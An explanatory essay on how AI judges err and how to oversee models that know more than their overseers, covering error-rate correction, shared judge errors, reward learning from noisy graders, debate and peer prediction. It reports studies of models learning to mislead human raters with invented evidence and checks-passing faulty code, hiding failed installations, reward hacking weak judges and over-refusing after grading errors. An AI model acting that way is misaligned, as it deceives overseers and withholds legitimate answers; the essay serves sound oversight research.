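If an operator knows how often a judge makes each error, it can correct the reported violation rate. Sensitivity is the share of violating responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The judge's flags include both the violations it catches and its false alarms:

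observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

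Suppose a judge flags 12% of a chatbot's responses as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92. The true rate of harmful responses is (0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.72, or 5.6%. Of every 1,000 responses, the judge flags 120, and about 44 of those flags are correct.

Suppose another chatbot often discusses obscure people, and the judge's specificity on its responses is only 0.88. If the judge again flags 12%, the top of the fraction is zero, so the estimated violation rate is also zero. The judge would flag 120 of 1,000 acceptable responses by mistake, which accounts for every flag. With a specificity of 0.85, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible and would suggest that the error rates came from unsuitable examples or too few of them.

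Small samples make the correction very uncertain. Suppose the operator tested the judge in the first example on 100 known violations and 200 known acceptable responses, then used it to grade 1,000 new ones. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0% to 11%. Testing the judge on 1,000 acceptable responses instead of 200 narrows this to about 2% to 9%. Testing it on more known violations would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the chatbot's responses are acceptable and a small error in the specificity estimate affects all of them.

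### Why one correction cannot serve every system

The formula still works if violations are more common in the examples used to test the judge than in the chatbot's responses, but it fails if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the two sets. A small denominator makes this worse because it magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which correction made a wrong comparison worse. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table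 shows the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels for each model, adjusted by the judge | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The last method starts with each model's accuracy on a sample of its answers that people labelled. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on that sample. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge has little effect on the estimate. Only this method put Gemma ahead, though it greatly overstated the lead.

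Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before applying the same correction to them all, but this doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models had almost equal accuracy, and the judge's reliability did not clearly differ between them. A shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

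A judge's error rates may also depend on how the user talks to the chatbot. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about 180 invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions, some of which pressed the model to answer. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 on 288 responses was 0.916, measured against another language model's labels. But it wrongly flagged 2.6% of acceptable responses in one condition and 33.3% in another. Those figures come from only 38 and 21 responses, and Crayton could not rule out that the true error rates were equal.

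The clearer result comes from 300 matched cases. According to the scorer, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. According to the other language model, the increase was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Crayton tried to correct a similar comparison using separate error rates for each prompt. The estimate fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval, from −14.6 to +19.7, was too wide to be useful.

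A safety benchmark that corrected its scores would therefore need a labelled sample from each chatbot, and perhaps from each country and language.

### Errors that judges share

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors less when the judges make the same mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But suppose all five misjudge the same 10% of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but the vote is wrong 11% of the time, and adding more judges could never bring that below 10%.

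Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the match rate was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

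These shared errors distort scores when one model's answers are used to grade other models. The judge passes wrong answers that match its own and fails correct answers to questions it got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Rankings can also be distorted, because a judge tends to inflate scores especially for models from its own company.

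Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in judges that assessed written answers without a reference. They measured how alike two models are as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Nine judges graded 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

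Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They warn that this could undermine juries of models. Their similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions, so judges may not share errors about defamation to the same degree.

### How a judge's errors reach the model it trains

Yue and Vance studied what happens when a grader's verdicts become the rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that are rewarded. In 814 runs, they trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering was therefore the better choice only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions, and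 they then tested the model on new ones.

At their ordinary setting, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted an answer only if it assigned a probability above 98% to the answer being right. It assigned 96% to "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

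Llama correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training questions. After training, it refused to name 98% of them, but only 1% of the present-day capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused, so training had not erased most of the answers.

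To test whether those 12 verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed set of verdicts based on another judge's rejections. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers:

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

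A strict grader causes some refusals wherever its errors fall, since there were refusals even when none of the 12 verdicts was a rejection. But the 12 verdicts also mattered when the grader was lenient. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the capitals when all 12 verdicts were right and 90% when all were wrong. These figures each average only two or three runs, but the differences are large.

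A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the problem. The vote told right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did, but on the strictest setting it rejected ten or eleven of the 12 correct answers. Models trained on its verdicts refused to name 95% of the capitals that Llama had known and 85% of those that Qwen had known. A looser version of the vote rejected only two to four of the 12, but the researchers didn't train a model with it.

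The loss did not show in overall scores. Models trained by the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained by graders that were equally strict but rejected correct answers at random. The judges had concentrated the refusals on certain subjects without increasing the total. On a more lenient setting, two of the judges gave Llama almost the same score for true accuracy as on their ordinary setting, but it already refused about 40% of the former-state capitals.

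Other runs support the defenders of noisy judges. One grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen in a way that no model could predict. The model learned to give those answers on the training questions, where the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36%, no more than chance, so the effect of the random errors did not carry over.

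The grader's information about individual answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions either. Training with graders that had the right answers corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than training with a grader based on the untrained model's own most frequent answers. But a preference for one form of answer did carry over. When a grader usually accepted long answers, even wrong ones, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

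A model can therefore learn a grading error if the error depends on something the model can detect in a new question or answer, such as the subject or the length.

### What this implies for grading harms

Training a chatbot on the verdicts of a judge that flags most true statements about little-known officials could similarly teach it to refuse all questions about them, including whether a court had convicted a councillor of fraud. Its violation rate would fall, because a refusal defames nobody, and its benchmark score would improve. A safety judge normally gives a refusal full marks, while "I don't know" earned only half a point in the trivia experiments, so the incentive to refuse could be stronger here.

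A model could learn the form of answers that were wrongly graded safe. If the judge passes false accusations that include dates and case numbers, the model could learn to add such details to new accusations without memorizing any particular one the judge had passed.

No experiment has yet shown either effect in harm grading. Yue and Vance trained small models on short factual answers, with a penalty that kept the models close to their original behaviour. They began to test refusals, using 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in particular categories. The task therefore could not test the effect, and they trained no models on it. Judges of defamation may or may not have blind spots as concentrated as the one for former states.

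An operator can look for such a blind spot before training by giving the judge statements known to be true and counting its rejections by subject. After training, the operator can also count the model's refusals by subject. Yue and Vance also tried removing the judge and rewarding a model for the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on. This kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals and on average matched training with the answer key. This method would be risky for defamation, because a model that consistently repeats a false accusation would be rewarded for it.

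### Acting on a judge's advice

A judge's errors can also spread without any training, when a model revises its answer on the judge's advice. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained 1,664 constraints a program could check, such as a required length or keyword. A judge listed what it thought was wrong with each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and the program checked it again.

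The responses initially met 84% of the constraints. After the model revised them using a blind judge's advice, they met 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without advice, they met 87%. The model fixed about as many failed constraints with the advice (90) as without it (98), but the advice led it to break 331 constraints it had already met, compared with 56 without advice. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else.

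Kumar and colleagues did not give this judge the task, so it had to guess what the instructions required. Most deployed judges get at least the user's request. In a smaller test with 300 responses, a judge was given the request with the constraints removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt. Its advice still caused the share of constraints met to fall by 8 points, to 14 points below the share reached by a model told only to revise.

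Over three rounds of advice from the judge that saw only the response, the share of constraints met on the same 300 responses fell each time, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

A test with factual questions is closer to grading fact-dependent harms, because the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. The judge's advice lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but just telling the model to revise lowered it by 3.0, so the advice may have done little harm. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, advice lowered accuracy by 7.3 points when the judge lacked the source and raised it by 15.7 when the judge had it.

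Showing the judge the source did not always help. With the original judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, advice based on the source raised accuracy on the factual questions by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. An operator who wants a judge to correct a chatbot's claims about real people should therefore compare the corrected responses with the originals and with versions the chatbot revised without advice.

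## What this means for overseeing models that know more than their overseers

The same problem arises on a larger scale when developers train a model that knows more than the people or models checking it. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot fully check. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of this research uses the overseer's verdicts as training signals, so an overseer's mistakes can shape the next model.

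### Unfollowed reasoning and unobserved facts

An overseer may be unable to check an answer because it can't follow the reasoning (a reasoning gap) or because it hasn't observed a fact the answer depends on (an observation gap).

Mathematics has a reasoning gap without an observation gap. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) notes that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and cites a formal proof. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It needs no facts about the world and works no matter how much cleverer the prover is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is much less work than checking the proof themselves.

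With fact-dependent harms, the reasoning is often trivial. If a councillor took a bribe, a chatbot that says so has not defamed him. The overseer needs to know whether he took it, and a proof checker can't help with that.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when training ignores an observation gap. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. The user sees only the log. Let *s* be what happened, *o* what the user saw, *G*(*s*) the true value of what happened, and *B*(*s* | *o*) the probability the user gives to *s* after seeing *o*. The user rates the log at

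*G*obs(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*), summed over everything that might have happened.

Training then maximises *G*obs instead of *G*. If the user takes a clean log as a sign of success, the assistant gets more reward for hiding a failed installation than for admitting it. Lang and colleagues proved that when such training produces a policy worse than the best available one, the model makes its work look better than it is, gives up real value to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees.

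They also found that developers who know how the user forms beliefs can sometimes correct for what the user can't see by working out the true values from the user's feedback. In other realistic cases, the feedback isn't enough, however many comparisons the user makes.

### Debate when only the debaters have read the text

Debate, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known proposal for helping a weaker overseer. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so each side will point out the other's errors to the judge.

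Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on difficult questions about science-fiction stories, typically around 5,000 words long. A debate went as follows:

1. Two copies of a model read the story. The researchers assigned one copy the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.
2. Each copy wrote up to 150 words for its answer, without seeing what the other was writing.
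3. They read each other's arguments and wrote again, for three rounds in total.
4. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified.
5. A judge who had not read the story read the debate and chose an answer, under instructions to trust only verified quotations.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, wrong half of the time, and the judge can question it. The model judge in these results was GPT-4 Turbo:

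| What the judge had | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | About 89% or more, from an earlier study |

Making the models more persuasive made judges more accurate after a debate but less accurate after hearing a single adviser.

These models are now old, but the experiment's design explains much of the gain. The debaters had the story and the judge did not, and a program guaranteed that the verified quotations came from the story. Debate therefore closed part of an observation gap by giving the judge evidence from the text.

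Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, only the debaters had an article containing the answer. Judges that read a debate did better than judges working without the article, but not better than judges that had read the article. In the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same material as the debaters, and debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

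An operator who already has the deciding record should therefore give it to the judge. Debate is more useful when the record is too long for the judge to read or when the debaters can reach records that the judge can't.

### Debate over disputed and little-known facts

More recent experiments have moved from stories to claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge 121 claims about COVID-19 with GPT-4o as debater or adviser, and gave the models relevant sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single adviser.

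The single adviser did the most harm when it argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started with the right answer. In 140 such sessions, only 49.3% of the judges kept the right answer. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views about COVID-19. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no hidden text, so their advantage came from what they had learned in training. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose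 between two statements, so 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

AI judges gained less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Grouping AI judges into panels did not significantly improve their accuracy. In panels of copies of one model, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's wrong answer more often than a lone incorrect judge switched to the right one.

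*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the solver. The critic had no clear effect in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Letting the models reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so one good critique may be enough.

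Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition is important for fact-dependent harms. A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input by working through that input, but a judge with only the text cannot check a claim that a councillor never took a bribe.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested discussion among models that all had the same evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.5, prompted to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, decided whether a document supported a claim. Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above that of a single GPT-5 mini judge to 4.4 points below it. Because the panel used a different model, these differences don't isolate the effect of discussion. The agents' second-round arguments mostly stayed close to what the panel had already said, and Ji points out that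 discussion cannot add a source that none of the agents received.

### A bribery accusation with and without a record

Suppose a chatbot writes that a councillor has a bribery conviction from 2021, and the operator has two models debate the claim. The model defending it produces the 2021 judgment, which names the councillor and finds him guilty. Its opponent produces a 2023 appeal ruling that overturned the conviction. The debate's judge opens both documents on the courts' websites, checks that the case numbers match, and rejects the claim.

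The judge knew nothing about the case beforehand and needed little legal skill. A single adviser could have shown it only the 2021 judgment, and every quotation would have been genuine. Debate helped because the opponent had a reason to look for what the defender had left out.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 such accusations are false, and the judge can't tell which from the wording. In a debate, the truthful side finds a decisive record for 240 of the false accusations and 630 of the true ones, and the other side can't forge one. That leaves 130 accusations, 60 of them false. If the judge passes those 130, it makes 60 errors, compared with 300 if it had passed everything without a debate.

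Suppose the chatbot writes that the councillor took £5,000 in cash from a builder in an empty car park. One debater points out that he voted for the builder's planning application and was in debt at the time. The other replies that nobody has ever investigated him and that most of the council voted the same way. Both may be accurate, but neither can produce a witness, a bank record or a photograph, and each could make the same points whether or not the councillor took the money.

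Bayes' rule shows how much such a debate should change the judge's mind:

odds that the claim is false, after the debate = odds before × P(this debate | false) / P(this debate | true).

If the models would argue the same way in both cases, the fraction equals 1. Odds of 3 to 7 then stay at 3 to 7, and the chance that the accusation is false stays at 30%, even with more rounds or more eloquent debaters.

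Debate can even make the verdicts worse. If the judge sides with whoever argues better and the two models are equally skilled, it will be right about half the time, while passing every accusation would be right 70% of the time. In the reading experiment, the debater with the right answer had an advantage, but it could quote from a story. In the car-park case, neither debater knows which side is right.

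The judge learns from the debate that two models with strong reason to look for evidence found none. A judge that is allowed to abstain can then decline to give a verdict.

### Arguing over rules instead of facts

A debate can draw on many documents and still lack the one that would settle it. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety judge built around a debate, which starts by searching a collection of policy documents for clauses relevant to a chatbot's response. An attacker argues from those clauses that the response is harmful and a defender argues that it complies, usually for two rounds. A judge then scores the policy breach and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe.

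This makes it easy to change the rules. When the researchers replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, CourtGuard classified 100 edits with 90% accuracy and no retraining. The debate itself added less. With Llama-3-70B as the underlying model, CourtGuard averaged 86% accuracy across the safety benchmarks, the same as a single Llama-3-70B judge prompted to reason.

If CourtGuard graded the car-park accusation, it could retrieve the clause that defines defamation as a verifiably false claim. Attacker and defender could then argue about whether the accusation fits that definition, but the policy library doesn't contain the councillor's bank statements. Before it could apply the clause, the system would need a second search, of court records and news archives, and even that would probably find nothing about the car park.

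### Making the model supply the evidence

An operator could require the model to attach a supporting record to any claim that damages a named person or assures a user that something is safe, rather than expecting the judge to find the facts. The judge would open the record, check that it concerns the right person or object, and reject the claim if the record doesn't support it. The quotation checker in the reading experiment applied a simple version of this rule, since the judge could disregard any quotation the checker had not verified.

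The rule lets a judge supervise a model even when the judge has far less knowledge than the model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 damaging claims, of which 700 are true and 300 are false. The model can attach a convincing record to 500 of the true claims, and to 15 of the false ones because the record is out of date or concerns someone with the same name. The judge passes these 515 claims, of which about 3% are false. It rejects the other 285 false claims, but also 200 true ones.

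Those 200 are the downside of a rule that replaces "false" with "unsupported". In live use, that replacement may be reasonable for accusations of bribery, since there is little reason for a chatbot to make one it can't support. But the rule favours people whose misconduct never reached a court or newspaper. A benchmark that uses it should report the result as a rate of unsupported accusations, not of defamation.

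The burden of proof on the model is easier to justify for assurances of safety, since a model that can't show that a well is clean can recommend a test instead. For privacy, the model should have to show that a phone number is already public, not that it is real, because proving the number is real would make a leak worse.

The rule also gives models a reason to attach weak evidence. Seo and colleagues found that models often misrepresent the sources they cite, so someone or something other than the model has to open each record. An opposing model could help by searching for a later ruling or another person with the same name. The burden also can't create evidence, so although it stops the model from making the car-park accusation, nobody learns whether the councillor took the money.

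### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty without anyone needing to know the right answer. Each participant's answer is scored by how much it helps predict the other participants' answers. The idea is that people who have observed the same event will give related reports, while an invented report will be little help in predicting the others.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of participant *t*'s answer twice, before and after seeing participant *s*'s answer. Participant *s* then earns

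log P(answer of *t* | answer of *s*) − log P(answer of *t*),

added up over all the other participants and experts.

Suppose the question is whether a councillor has a bribery conviction. The expert at first estimates a 40% chance that the second model will answer yes. After reading a yes from the first model, the expert raises its estimate to 80%. If the second model does answer yes, the first model scores log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. An answer of "I don't know" that leaves the estimate at 40% scores zero.

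The expert can be much weaker than the model it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers to exam-style questions, then retrained it on peer prediction scores from an expert about one-sixtieth its size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

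This is promising for a reasoning gap, where several participants can work out the answer and the overseer can't, but much less so when the participants haven't observed the deciding fact. The guarantee that honesty is rewarded requires participants to start with the same expectations or to come from a large and varied population, and it doesn't cover collusion. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that the original version also needs each participant's private information to be related to the others'. Otherwise, giving the same answer every time earns at least as much reward as honesty.

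No language model has private information about the car park. If several models learned the same false rumour in training, each one's "yes" will predict the others', and they will all score well. A model that correctly doubts the rumour might lower the expert's estimate from 40% to 20% and lose 0.69. The method would better suit a workplace incident if five employees each saw part of it and reported separately.

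Shared errors also limit how much information extra models can add. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provided only about as much as 3.5 independent judges would.

### Training on human approval

A model that learns from an overseer's approval may become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to check each answer against the story, or ten minutes to check each program.

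Training hardly improved correctness, but people approved the outputs more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the stories and by 18.3 points on the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the set-up. The automatic reward for the story questions came from a model that never saw the story. The model in training saw only a fragment of it, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the fragment did not contain enough information to answer the question. Since the model in training could hardly learn to answer correctly, the obvious alternative was to learn to be persuasive.

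When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but it doesn't fully explain the original result.

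The criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally show the reward model the text, but it makes the study more relevant to fact-dependent harms. A judge that rewards or penalises accusations without any records to check them against is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. If no record exists, an operator can't fix that by lengthening the input.

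Debate during training can make a weak judge harder to fool when its disadvantage is in reasoning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

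The critic also needed word limits. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful explanation. The critic could find mistakes in a solution because the problem contained everything it needed. A critic of the car-park accusation would also be rewarded for persuading the judge, but it would have no mistake to find in the text.

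### When the answer key is wrong

Oversight experiments usually assume that somebody has the right answers, even if the judge doesn't see them. That assumption is becoming less safe as models overtake the experts who write those answers. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and compared AI agents' final answers with the physicists' own. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with web access, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the physicists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and the agent had been right in each of those cases.

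The one problem the agent failed involved something like an observation gap. The agent saw only a curve and had to work out which equation had produced it, while the physicist who wrote the problem had started from the equation.

Other answer keys have had more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark. Of 98 questions rejected in its audit, it attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Removing the 86 raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. A review that begins with rejected answers will miss cases where the model and the key share a mistake, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

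An overseer who treats every disagreement with the answer key as the model's error could therefore train a better model to copy worse answers. Changing the key whenever the model gives a convincing explanation would instead reward the model for being persuasive. The physicists avoided both problems by going back to the calculations, which they could check however persuasive the agent was.

Defamation labels need the same treatment but a different check. If a capable model rejects the label "false" on an accusation against a councillor, the benchmark's developers should look for the court record before they mark the model wrong. If they can't find a record that settles whether the accusation is true, they have no basis for keeping or reversing the label and should leave the accusation out of the score.
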